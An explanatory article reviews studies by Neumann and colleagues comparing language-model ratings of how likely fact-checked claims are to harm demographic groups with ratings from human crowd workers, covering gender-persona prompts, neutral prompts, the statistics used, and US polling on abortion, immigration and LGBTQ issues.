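# Whether language model ratings of claim harm match public opinion on abortion, immigration and LGBTQ issues

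## What a claim harm rating is, and which public it is compared with

A claim harm rating is a score for how likely a claim is to harm some demographic groups more than others. Fact-checking organizations can use these scores to decide which claims to check first. The scores can come from people or from a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Researchers have compared the two on claims about abortion, immigration, race and LGBTQ issues, which divide Americans. They asked models to rate claims with no viewpoint specified, as a man, as a woman, and as an average person. The meaning of a match or mismatch depends on what the score measures and on which people's ratings serve as the human benchmark for the model's.

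### Why fact-checkers rank claims

Far more claims appear online than professional fact-checkers can review. Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse, but Divisive*, describe fact-checking as five steps. Fact-checkers separate checkable claims from opinion, look for earlier checks of the same claims, decide which claims to check first, gather evidence, and reach a verdict. The third step is called claim prioritization, and a claim that ranks too low there gets no verdict, even if it is false.

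The obvious way to choose which claims to fact-check is by popularity. Until 2023 the American site Snopes had a stated policy of writing about the items that most readers were asking about. Neumann and colleagues call this a simple form of utilitarianism and object that it serves majority interests. A rumor that circulates in a small community may never attract enough questions to be prioritized, even if it does serious damage there. Considering expected harm to groups is one way to counter this. Another is a scheme by Sehat and colleagues, which Neumann and colleagues draw on. It has five dimensions: fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. Misinformation that targets vulnerable groups tends to rank high on several of them.

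It is hard to show that a given ranking produced a fair or unfair outcome, because there is no agreed standard for which claims should be checked, and many steps lie between a single fact-check and any effect on a community. Neumann and colleagues therefore suggest judging the process instead, particularly whether the groups with a stake in the ranking helped shape it. On this view, a process that discounts one group's concerns without good reason is unfair even if no one can trace a later harm to it.

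The main reasons to use a language model to rate claims are speed and cost. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) cites a report that ClaimHunter, an AI tool for selecting claims, made selection 70 to 80 percent more efficient at one fact-checking organization. The paper adds that rating misinformation exposes people to psychologically taxing material, which a model could read in their place. If the model could also reproduce the ratings of different groups, an organization could learn what women or men consider harmful without surveying them about each new batch of claims.

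The procedural argument is a problem for this plan, however, because a model that imitates women's ratings does not give any woman a part in the process. Agnew and colleagues have called this kind of inclusion illusory. Better imitation would not answer that objection, and poor imitation would make matters worse, because the organization would discount women's concerns while believing it had consulted them.

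### The question and its scale

In 2024 Neumann and colleagues asked paid American raters and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the same question: "How likely is this claim to disproportionately harm certain demographic groups more than others"? The question lists gender, race, nationality, religion and sexual orientation as examples of what might define a group, and the answer is a whole number from 1 to 6. In an earlier version of *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) labeled the ends of the scale for the models, 1 as "not at all likely" and 6 as "extremely likely". They also dropped "more than others" from the models' prompts, which changes the question little because "disproportionately" already makes the comparison.

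The scale has no midpoint, so an undecided rater has to lean toward 3 or 4. More importantly, the score measures how likely unequal harm is, not how severe the harm would be. One claim in the dataset is that ingesting borax, a cleaning agent, has health benefits. Anyone who acted on it could be harmed, but borax does not affect one race or religion more than another, so a low rating is reasonable. Human raters gave the health and science claims an average of about 1.3 out of 6, according to the figures in Neumann and colleagues. An organization that ranked claims by this score alone would put many dangerous health claims near the bottom, which is one reason to use it as only one of several inputs when prioritizing claims.

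### Three things a rating could measure

A score of 5 for a claim about abortion could be evidence of the harm the claim would cause, the harm people perceive in it, or the rater's position on abortion policy.

How much harm a claim would cause is a factual question. To measure it, someone would have to find out who came to believe the claim, what they did as a result, and who was worse off. A rating is at best a forecast of that harm. If ratings are meant to predict it, the majority can be mistaken, so a model that disagrees with the public is not necessarily wrong.

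Perceived harm is a matter of opinion, and a survey can measure it directly. The average rating that surveyed women give a claim is the average harm they perceive in it. If perceived harm is the target, a model playing a woman is wrong whenever its rating differs from women's answers by more than sampling error. Studies that compare models with human raters test only whether the models match perceived harm.

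Neumann and colleagues argue that women are especially pertinent sources on abortion misinformation because they are often the people it harms. That is a good reason to give weight to women's perceptions when estimating causal harm, though their perceptions can still be wrong. The same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to topics such as immigration, where neither women nor men as such are the group at risk.

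A harm rating is different from a position on policy. One of the claims that Neumann and colleagues had models rate is the false claim that a woman who has an abortion will never be able to have children. Someone who opposes abortion can still rate it as very likely to harm women, because it would frighten those who have had one and mislead those who are deciding, while someone who supports legal abortion might give it a 2, thinking that hardly anyone would believe it. Polls on abortion law can therefore suggest which groups might differ in their harm ratings, and in which direction, but they don't measure the ratings themselves.

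Two raters can also give the same score for opposite political reasons. Another of the claims is that minors in Minnesota can get abortions without parental consent. One rater might give it a 5 because it could stir up hostility to young women, and another because he is thinking of harm to religious families. Neumann and colleagues partly addressed this by asking human raters who saw harm in a claim to name the groups at risk. They also asked them to rate, on separate 1 to 6 scales, whether fact-checkers should prioritize the claim, how much it would interest the general public, and how false it appeared. They asked the models only for the harm score, so even when a model's score matches people's, the reason for it is unknown.

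### Whose view the prompt requests

Researchers get a rating from a language model by writing a prompt that a number would naturally complete. One template in the 2024 experiment ends with "I would rate it as a", for the model to complete. Another lists the six options and tells the model to answer without explaining its reasoning. Both were also meant to avoid refusals, since GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes replied that an AI language model has no personal opinions.

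The prompts differ in whose view they request:

- A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a member of a named group. The one in these experiments begins "Answer the following question as if you were a", followed by "man" or "woman". The fill-in template then repeats the gender just before the number.
- A neutral prompt is the same question with no group named.
- An average prompt is an instruction to give the view of the average person or of the population as a whole. Neumann and colleagues used the wording "from the perspective of an average person".

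Persona prompts and neutral prompts call for different human benchmarks. Ratings from the woman persona can be compared with women's ratings, and ratings from the man persona with men's. A neutral prompt has no such natural benchmark, because the answer could be read as the model's own estimate of the harm the claim would cause or as a guess at what people in general would answer. Neumann and colleagues also tried the wordings "a neutral perspective" and "a neutral person", but these are also ambiguous, since "neutral" can mean either impartial or typical. They tried all four wordings because, they concede, there is no gold standard for requesting an average or population-level view.

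With an average prompt, the difficulty lies in the human ratings, because their average depends on who gave them. Suppose women rate a claim 5 and men rate it 3. The average for a population that is half women is 4. In the 2024 dataset, 69 percent of the ratings came from men, and pooling ratings in that proportion would give 0.69 × 3 + 0.31 × 5, or about 3.6. A model that answered 4 would then appear to overstate the public's concern, even though 4 is the correct average for the balanced population. Comparing the model with women and men separately avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how well a particular set of raters represents American women and men at large.

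### Why matching means is not enough

Most comparisons of harm ratings use means. The gender gap, for instance, is women's mean rating of a claim minus men's. Means are easy to compute and test, but two groups can have the same mean even when they agree on very little.

Two groups can have the same mean rating but different response distributions, meaning the share of a group that gives each possible answer. Suppose half of group A answers 3 and half answers 4, while half of group B answers 1 and half answers 6. Both means are 3.5, but everyone in group A is near the middle of the scale, while group B is split between people who see no risk of unequal harm and people who think it extremely likely. An organization that checks any claim to which a sizable share of some group gives a 6 would check this one based on group B's answers but not group A's.

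Total variation distance, one of two common measures of distance between distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares for every possible answer. Here the groups differ by 0.5 at each of the answers 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the distance is half of 2, or 1. This is the maximum distance, and it means the groups have no answers in common, so everyone in group A would have to change their answer to reproduce group B's distribution.

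The Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far the answers would have to move. To turn A into B, the half of the group at 3 has to move two steps down to 1, and the half at 4 has to move two steps up to 6. The average move is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 points. The same number comes from the cumulative shares, that is, the share of each group that gives a certain answer or a lower one. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute differences between them:

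| Answer | Share of A | Share of B | A, cumulative | B, cumulative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | | 2 |

The measures can rank two errors differently. If group C splits evenly between 2 and 5, its total variation distance from A is again 1, because A and C share no answers, but its Wasserstein distance from A is only 1, half as far as B. The Wasserstein distance is usually more informative for a scale on which 5 is close to 6 and far from 1. It is also never smaller than the difference between the means, so a large difference in means guarantees a large distance, but the distance can be large even when the means are equal.

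This matters because people's ratings vary widely. Men's ratings of the abortion claims in the same dataset had a standard deviation of 1.82 points on the six-point scale, according to Neumann and colleagues. Part of that spread comes from differences between the claims, but the ratings were far from clustered around 3. A model may give nearly the same number each time. In the 2024 experiment, the model ran at temperature 0, where it almost always picks its most probable answer. Such a model can match a group's mean rating and still miss most of the disagreement within the group.

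Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that their tests compare only means, that some users may care more about variance or skew, and that the tests could be adapted. Other researchers estimate the whole distribution. Some use persona sampling, in which the model answers many times, each time as one respondent. Others use distribution estimates, in which the model states the percentages directly.

### How far Americans differ

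In 2024 Neumann and colleagues looked for topics on which women and men might disagree about harm, and took the topics for these experiments from the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of American voters' attitudes. In that survey, 51.4 percent of women and 42.8 percent of men said they would be upset if the Supreme Court reduced abortion rights. Most of this gap arose because more men than women, 34.3 percent compared with 27.7 percent, would have been neither pleased nor upset. Similar shares of women (20.9 percent) and men (22.9 percent) would have been pleased.

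Women and men differed less on other subjects. On immigration, 74.9 percent of women and 69.5 percent of men favored letting unauthorized immigrants stay and eventually qualify for citizenship, with or without conditions. Another 12.3 percent of women and 14.8 percent of men wanted to make all unauthorized immigrants felons and send them back. Women were somewhat more likely than men to think that the federal government treats white people better than Black people, and to favor letting transgender people use bathrooms that match their gender identity. Neumann and colleagues call the differences relatively small but statistically significant.

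Earlier research had found that women on average put more weight on equality and social welfare than men do, so the researchers reasoned that women might also see more harm in claims that threaten particular groups. They therefore expected women and men to disagree about abortion, Black Americans, immigration and LGBTQ issues, and to mostly agree about sports, entertainment, weather, health and national politics. The direction of this prediction is reasonable, but the survey doesn't show how large the gender gap in ratings should be, because no formula converts an 8.6-point difference in the share of people who would be upset into points on a scale from 1 to 6.

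The 2020 figures also predate *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision in which the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and women's and men's views on abortion have since diverged. *Do abortion attitudes differ by gender?* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 64 percent of women and 55 percent of men said abortion should be legal in all or most cases. That gap is as wide as any Pew has found in two decades, and for much of that time there was no significant gap. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026) reports a wider gap in a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Gallup, in which 55 percent of women and 38 percent of men favored legality in all or most circumstances. The answer options may account for some of the discrepancy between the surveys, since Gallup offers "legal only in a few circumstances" where Pew offers "illegal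 in most cases".

The gap between women and men on abortion depends on the question. In the Pew survey, they differed by 13 points on whether the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman, but did not differ meaningfully on whether an embryo is a person with rights. Sampling error also makes the gap uncertain. In May 2025, Gallup found a 20-point gap between the shares of women and men who call themselves pro-choice. A year later the gap was 8 points, although neither women's nor men's answers had changed by a statistically meaningful amount.

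Women and men also differ only modestly on transgender issues. In November 2025, 77 percent of men and 69 percent of women told Pew that they would be uncomfortable with transgender athletes on teams that do not match their birth sex (Hartig 2026, *Most Americans are uncomfortable with transgender athletes on sports teams*). In Gallup's May 2026 tables, 38 percent of women and 34 percent of men called changing one's gender morally acceptable, a difference within the margin of error (Gallup 2026).

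| Survey question | Women | Men | Women minus men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset if Supreme Court reduced abortion rights (2020) | 51.4% | 42.8% | 8.6 | Neumann and colleagues |
| Allow transgender people to use bathrooms of identified gender (2020) | 55.3% | 47.9% | 7.4 | Neumann and colleagues |
| Federal government treats white people better (2020) | 50.3% | 46.1% | 4.2 | Neumann and colleagues |
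| Citizenship for unauthorized immigrants without penalties (2020) | 19.0% | 15.3% | 3.7 | Neumann and colleagues |
| Abortion legal in all or most cases (January 2026) | 64% | 55% | 9 | Hartig and colleagues |
| Medication abortion legal in own state (January 2026) | 57% | 52% | 5 | Hartig and colleagues |
| Abortion legal in all or most circumstances (May 2026) | 55% | 38% | 17 | Hogenboom-Jones |
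| Uncomfortable with transgender athletes on such teams (November 2025) | 69% | 77% | −8 | Hartig |
| Changing one's gender morally acceptable (May 2026) | 38% | 34% | 4 | Gallup |
| Same-sex marriages should be valid (May 2026) | 66% | 63% | 3 | Gallup |

Party and religion divide Americans far more than gender does on abortion. *Public Opinion on Abortion* (Mitchell, 2026) breaks down the same Pew survey by group. Counting independents who lean toward each party, 84 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans wanted abortion legal in all or most cases, a gap of 48 points, compared with 9 between women and men. The range across religious groups was wider, from 24 percent of White evangelical Protestants to 57 percent of Catholics and 82 percent of people with no religious affiliation. The difference between women and men was mostly among Republicans. Two-thirds of Republican men and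 58 percent of Republican women wanted abortion illegal in all or most cases, while Democratic women and men were only two points apart.

The pattern on transgender issues is similar. Hartig reports that 91 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats are uncomfortable with transgender athletes playing on teams that do not match their birth sex. Gallup found that 60 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans consider changing one's gender morally acceptable. In Gallup's May 2024 poll, 67 percent of people who identify with no religion called it acceptable, compared with less than half of those who identify with one.

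In February 2025, Pew found that 66 percent of adults favored requiring transgender athletes to compete on teams that match their birth sex, and 56 percent favored protecting transgender people from discrimination in jobs, housing and public spaces. Those shares add up to 122 percent, so at least 22 percent of adults must have favored both. Someone who favored both could well rate a false claim about transgender people as harmful, and a poll about sports teams would not reveal that.

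The party difference is large enough that the raters' politics could skew the human benchmark. Neumann and colleagues list gender, race, age, education and sexual orientation among the details they collected about their raters, but not party or religion. If the women in a small group of raters happened to be more Democratic than American women in general, or the men more Republican than American men in general, part of the gender gap in their ratings would be a difference between parties. A model that showed a smaller gap might then be closer to the public than to the benchmark.

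## GPT-3.5 rating 160 claims as a man, as a woman and with no gender named

*Diverse, but Divisive*, by Neumann and colleagues, was the first study to directly compare a model's ratings of claim harm with people's. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. The study tested whether the model's ratings as a woman and as a man differ as much as those of real women and men. It also examined whose ratings the model's answers resemble when the prompt names no gender.

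On nearly every topic, GPT-3.5's ratings as a man and as a woman differed more than the ratings of actual men and women did. When no gender was named, its ratings of abortion claims were closer to men's than to women's. Both findings depend on the ratings of 27 people, so it matters how the researchers chose the claims, recruited the raters and tested the differences.

### How the researchers built the dataset

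The TopicMisinfo dataset contains 160 claims. Most came from Google's Fact-Check API, a service for searching fact-checks published by outlets such as Snopes, PolitiFact and Full Fact. The researchers searched it by topic and kept recent fact-checks in English. Fact-checkers had therefore already prioritized every claim found this way. The dataset can show how a model rates the claims fact-checkers choose, but it is less informative about the much larger number they pass over.

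The other 26 claims are attention checks, which the researchers call "gold" claims. Some are obviously true (a circle is round) and the rest are obviously false (the largest tree forms a land bridge between Earth and Mars). There is no reason to think they harm one group more than another.

The 19 abortion claims are a varied set. Besides the claims about infertility and about minors in Minnesota, Neumann and colleagues list these in the supplement to their 2025 follow-up:

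- Abortion can cause permanent psychological damage, including "post-abortion syndrome".
- The US Department of Defense pays for troops' abortions.
- The Georgia politician Stacey Abrams suggested that abortions can ease inflation.

The claim about psychological damage could clearly harm women in particular, but a rater might think the claim about Abrams harms women, Black Americans or no group at all. An average over the topic mixes these cases, as do the averages for the other divisive topics. One claim about Black Americans is that existing technology could engineer crops to make only Black people infertile, while one of the immigration claims is about a Texas farmer who supposedly posed as Joe Biden to get free labor from immigrants.

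| Topic | False claims | True claims | Men's ratings | Women's ratings | Men's ratings per claim | Women's ratings per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 13 | 6 | 119 | 61 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Black Americans | 6 | 6 | 78 | 37 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Illegal immigration | 11 | 3 | 88 | 37 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| LGBTQ | 10 | 4 | 93 | 45 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| US politics | 38 | 5 | 280 | 120 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Health and science | 9 | 1 | 71 | 30 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
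| Entertainment | 5 | 4 | 63 | 23 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Weather and climate | 3 | 5 | 42 | 21 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Sports | 3 | 2 | 27 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Attention checks | 11 | 15 | 199 | 141 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

The researchers hired American raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, at $15 to $20 an hour, and collected 1,998 ratings. They kept only workers who correctly judged more than 80 percent of the attention checks as true or false, and removed cases where someone rated the same claim twice. This left 1,592 ratings from 27 workers, or about 59 each. The attention checks filter out people who click without reading, but they don't make the remaining workers representative of Americans.

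In the counts from Neumann and colleagues, men gave 69 percent of the ratings (861 of 1,252) when attention checks are excluded and 67 percent when they are included. White workers gave 66 percent of the ratings, Asian workers 25 percent and Black workers 2 percent. At that rate, only two or three of the 115 ratings of claims about Black Americans would have come from Black workers, so the human benchmark on this topic mostly reflects what White and Asian workers think would harm Black people. The comparison covers only women and men because no worker identified as non-binary.

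### The two persona prompts and their neutral versions

The two persona prompts differ in where the claim appears, how the model is to answer, and how often they mention gender. Here they are in order, for the woman persona:

| Part | Fill-in prompt | Options prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim | "Answer the following question as if you were a woman" |
| 2 | "Answer the following question as if you were a woman" | The harm question, with the 1–6 scale |
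| 3 | The harm question, with the 1–6 scale | The options 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | "As a woman", then an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a rating | The claim |
| 5 | | An instruction to answer without explaining |

The neutral versions leave out every mention of gender and change nothing else.

The researchers collected as many answers from the model as they had from people. For a claim rated by seven women and three men, they prompted the model seven times as a woman, three times as a man and ten times with no gender named. At temperature 0, however, the seven answers given as a woman are nearly identical.

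### How the exaggeration statistic works

People and the model might use the scale differently, with one using all of it and the other avoiding the ends. To keep this from looking like a difference of opinion, the researchers converted each rating to a z-score by subtracting the average rating from the same source (people or the model) and dividing by that source's standard deviation. The topic figures in the 2025 supplement imply that the human ratings averaged about 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. A human rating of 4 therefore becomes a z-score of (4 − 2.2) / 1.8, or about 1, which is one standard deviation above the human average.

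For each claim, they then calculated:

exaggeration = (|persona gap| − |human gap|) / √(1 + human variance + model variance)

The persona gap is the woman persona's mean z-score minus the man persona's, and the human gap is women's mean z-score minus men's. The vertical bars denote absolute values, so the numerator compares the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs. The variances measure how much people's z-scores for that claim vary and how much the model's do. Claims with widely varying ratings count for less, and the 1 keeps the denominator from approaching zero when ratings barely vary.

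Suppose three women and six men rate a claim. The women average 0.6 and the men 0.1, so the human gap is 0.5. The woman persona always gives 1.0 and the man persona always gives −0.2, so the persona gap is 1.2 and the numerator is 0.7. If the human variance is 0.8 and the variance of the model's nine answers is 0.32, the denominator is √2.12, or about 1.46. The exaggeration for this claim is 0.7 / 1.46, or about 0.48.

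The score for a topic is the average over its claims. Zero means the persona gaps were as wide as the human gaps on average, after the weighting, and a positive score means they were wider. The score can't easily be converted to points on the six-point scale, because the researchers standardized the human and model ratings separately.

One side effect of removing the minus signs is that the model can get a perfect score of zero even when it reverses the difference between men and women, as long as the gap is the right size. If women rated a claim more harmful than men did, but the model rated it less harmful as a woman than as a man, the statistic would not reflect the reversal.

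The other is that chance makes the human gap look wider than it is. Suppose that women and men agree about a claim, but individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With about three women and six men, the two averages will still typically differ by about 0.55. The model's answers hardly vary, so chance does not widen its gap in the same way. This makes it harder to find that the model exaggerates the human gap, which counts in favor of the positive results.

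To test whether a topic's score could be due to chance, the researchers used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the observed data. They assumed for the test that people and the model rate alike for each gender. For each claim, they pooled men's ratings with the man persona's, drew new "human" and "model" ratings from the pool at random, and did the same for women. They then recalculated the topic's score from these draws, repeating the process 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that gave a higher score than the observed one.

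The researchers tested only for scores above zero, so their method could show that a persona gap was too wide but not that it was too narrow (erosion).

### Gaps on topics where people agree

The persona gaps were significantly too wide in 17 of the 20 tests:

| Topic | Fill-in prompt | Options prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Health and science | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Black Americans | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Abortion | 0.56 | 0.24 |
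| US politics | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Weather and climate | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Entertainment | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Illegal immigration | 0.22 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| LGBTQ | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Attention checks | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Sports | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

If there had been no exaggeration anywhere, about one test in 20 would have come out significant by chance at the 5 percent level.

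The largest score is for health and science, where women's and men's mean ratings were only 0.05 points apart. Under the fill-in prompt, health claims scored higher than abortion claims, and weather claims scored higher than claims about immigration or LGBTQ issues. If the model were only magnifying real disagreements, scores should be highest on the divisive topics and close to zero where people agree. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as a woman or as a man seems to have been enough to produce a difference, whether or not women and men disagree about the topic. Even the attention checks show a small but significant gap.

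The scores for US politics are high under both prompts. This matters in practice because US politics is the largest topic in the dataset and makes up a large part of the English-language claims in Google's database. The model also tended to rate these claims as more harmful than people did. Neumann and colleagues suggest that it may have counted political parties among the groups a claim could harm, while people mostly did not. That might explain the high ratings, but not why they would differ between the woman and man personas.

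The options prompt produced less exaggeration overall. The researchers suspect that the fill-in prompt exaggerates more because it mentions gender twice, the second time just before the number, where it may push the model toward stereotypes. This is plausible but untested, since the prompts also differ in where the claim appears and whether they list the options. The explanation also doesn't fit the LGBTQ claims, where the options prompt exaggerated more. Running the fill-in prompt without its second mention of gender would be a simple test.

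The researchers point out that an organization would need human ratings to choose the better prompt, and using the model was supposed to save the work of collecting them. The best prompt could also depend on the model. Several newer models that Neumann and colleagues tested in their follow-up made the opposite mistake on divisive topics, producing gaps that were too narrow.

### Whose ratings the neutral prompt matched

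The researchers measured how far the model's ratings under neutral prompts were from women's and from men's. For each claim, they squared the difference between women's mean z-score and the model's, then averaged the squares over the topic. They did the same for men. The neutral ratings more closely resemble those of the group with the smaller mean squared error.

| Topic | Women's error, fill-in | Men's error, fill-in | p-value | Women's error, options | Men's error, options | p-value |
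|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 2.16 | 0.86 | <0.001 | 1.69 | 0.57 | <0.001 |
| Illegal immigration | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 2.04 | 1.16 | 0.04 |
| US politics | 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| LGBTQ | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Black Americans | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Health and science | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Entertainment | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
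| Weather and climate | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| Sports | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Attention checks | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

On abortion, the neutral ratings were much closer to men's ratings than to women's under both prompts, but still not especially close to men's. An error of 0.86 means that the model typically missed men's average rating of a claim by about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with about 1.5 for women's.

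The p-values come from another bootstrap. This time the researchers pooled women's and men's ratings of each claim, drew new groups of the original sizes from the pool, and left the model's ratings alone. The p-value is the share of 10,000 repetitions in which the two errors were further apart than in the real data. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix ignores which direction counts as "further apart". Followed literally, it would give abortion a p-value near 1, so the published values presumably come from code that matches the formula in the main text.)

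Four of the 20 tests were significant, and one would be expected by chance. In all four, the neutral ratings were closer to men's, but the results for immigration (p = 0.04) and US politics (p = 0.03) each appeared under only one of the prompts. A standard correction for running 20 tests would require a p-value below 0.0025, and only the abortion results fall below that threshold.

The other results are weak evidence that the model was balanced. Women and men rated claims about sports or entertainment so similarly that the model could hardly have been much closer to one group than the other. On LGBTQ claims, the model was closer to men under both prompts, by about as much as it was closer to women on claims about Black Americans under the fill-in prompt. About three women rated each claim, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

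### Whether the abortion result holds up

Sampling noise is an obvious possible explanation, because fewer women than men rated each claim. A small group's average tends to be further from the average a large group would give, which adds to the measured error however good the model is. The expected addition is the variance of individual ratings divided by the number of raters.

If the variance is 1, noise adds about 0.31 (1 / 3.2) to women's error and 0.16 (1 / 6.3) to men's, which accounts for 0.15 of the difference between the two errors. The observed difference was 1.30 under the fill-in prompt and 1.12 under the options prompt, so noise leaves most of it unexplained.

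This calculation assumes that the ratings are spread evenly over the claims. An uneven spread would add more noise, but noise would add only 0.95 to women's error even in the most extreme case, where 18 claims have one rating each from women and the last claim has all the others. A variance of 1 is probably too high for women. Neumann and colleagues report that women's ratings of abortion claims had a standard deviation of 1.36 points, or about 0.76 after dividing by the overall human standard deviation of 1.8. The variance is therefore less than 0.6, and part of it reflects differences between claims.

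So the gap in errors is real for these raters, but it doesn't follow that the model had adopted a male point of view. Let w, m and g be the z-scores of women, men and the neutral prompt for a claim. Then:

(w − g)² − (m − g)² = 2 × (w − m) × ((w + m) / 2 − g)

When women see more harm than men do, the neutral rating has a larger error for women whenever it is below the midpoint between the two groups. On abortion claims, the human averages are z-scores of about 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men. If that gap were the same on every claim, the difference in error of 1.15 that remains under the fill-in prompt after subtracting noise would put the neutral average at about 0.4, slightly below men's. The model and the men both rated abortion claims relatively low on harm, but the reasons may be quite different. The model's remaining error suggests that its ratings often differed from men's on which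 abortion claims were harmful.

The comparison is relative because a z-score measures each rating against the rater's own average. If the model gave abortion claims an average of 4.93, as women did, but rated other claims much higher than people do, its overall average might be 3.6 instead of 2.2. With a standard deviation of 1.8, its z-score for abortion would then be (4.93 − 3.6) / 1.8, or about 0.7. That would be closer to men's z-score than to women's, even though its average rating for abortion claims matched women's.

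The attention checks can show whether this happened. People rated them at about 1.07, a z-score of roughly −0.6. If it did happen, a model that rated them 1 would have a z-score of about −1.4 and a squared error of around 0.66. The error under the fill-in prompt was 0.01, which almost rules this scenario out. The error under the options prompt was 0.70, which fits the scenario quite well, although the model could also have produced that error by rating some trivial claims as harmful. The fill-in result is therefore good evidence that the model's actual ratings of abortion claims were closer to men's, while the options result only shows that they were low compared with its ratings of other claims.

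The options prompt exaggerated gender gaps less, but when it named no gender, GPT-3.5's ratings of claims such as "a circle is round" were much further from people's ratings.

The more serious weakness is that the ratings may have come from only a few people. The bootstrap draws individual ratings as if each came from a different person, but the same workers rated many claims. If one woman tends to see great harm in everything about abortion, she raises women's average on every claim she rates. The researchers removed duplicates, so no woman could supply more than 19 of the 61 ratings of abortion claims. At least four women therefore rated these claims, but there may not have been many more. If women each rated as many claims as men did, about nine women took part in the whole study.

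Suppose that half the variance in ratings comes from raters' general tendencies, and that the women all rated about the same number of claims. With nine women, the uncertainty in their average for the topic would be twice as large as if all 61 ratings were independent, and with four, nearly three times as large. The p-values below 0.001 are therefore too small, and the tests of exaggeration have the same problem. A bootstrap that resampled workers, keeping each worker's ratings together, would estimate the uncertainty better. With so few women, the uncertainty might well be too large to say much about American women in general.

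Neumann and colleagues also warn that some raters may have used a language model to do the work. If so, the human benchmark would partly consist of model output, and the real differences between people and the model would probably be larger than the measured ones.

### Why the errors could make prioritization unfair

Neumann and colleagues argue that both errors could make claim prioritization less fair. Some fact-checkers aim to serve a particular community, as Univision does with Spanish speakers in the United States. They might use a model to find claims that their community considers much more harmful than other people do. If the model predicts disagreements that don't exist, claims that both groups see as similarly harmful will go to the top of the list.

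Suppose an organization serving women ranks claims by the gap between the model's ratings as a woman and as a man. Women and men both rate a health claim 1, but the model rates it 3 as a woman and 1 as a man. This false gap of 2 points would put the claim ahead of an abortion claim that women rate 1.5 points higher than men, if the model got that gap right. The organization would spend time on a claim that doesn't especially worry women, while misinformation that does worry them would circulate for longer.

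The neutral prompt could cause a problem that is harder to notice, because an editor may think that leaving gender out is impartial. If the ratings of abortion claims are low, those claims will wait behind others that women consider less harmful, without anyone having to decide that men's views should count for more. The z-scores are a reasonable measure for a ranked list, because a claim's place depends on how its rating compares with the others. The result for the options prompt is therefore relevant too, even though its actual ratings may not have been low.

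The argument is partly that women's views on abortion misinformation deserve particular weight. An organization that disagreed, and wanted only to reflect a public that is half women, would aim for the midpoint between women's and men's ratings. It would also have reason to worry, because the neutral ratings were below that midpoint too.

The researchers recommend testing models carefully before using them for this purpose, and expect that crowd workers will still have to supply new ratings as opinions change. Collecting enough ratings is demanding. The researchers' own dataset had nearly 1,600, which was enough to detect a large difference on abortion, but it included about three ratings from women per claim and almost none from Black raters on the claims about Black Americans.

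## Nine models on the same claims: gender gaps too wide, then too narrow

For *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (2026), Neumann and colleagues had nine models rate the TopicMisinfo claims as a man and as a woman. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo exaggerated the gender gap. GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and three models from other companies mostly gave similar ratings in both roles on abortion, immigration, race and LGBTQ issues, so their gaps were much narrower than the gap between real women and men.

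The human benchmark is the same set of ratings from 27 workers. There is reason to suspect that the women and men among them disagreed with each other more than American women and men do. If so, some of the newer models were closer to the public than they appear.

### Two ways to judge a simulated gap

The nine models are three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024), GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Meta's Llama 3, Mistral Large and Amazon's Titan Text Premier. GPT-5-mini is the only reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem before answering. Each model rated each claim at least 10 times as a woman and 10 times as a man, at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some variation between answers.

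Neumann and colleagues judged the gaps in two ways. The first needs no human ratings, only topics where an organization is confident it knows what people would say. The researchers expected no gap on attention checks such as "A circle is round" and some gap on abortion. The second compares the model's gap on each claim with the gap between women's and men's ratings of it.

Both comparisons start from the same quantity:

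g = (mean rating as a woman − mean rating as a man) − expected gap

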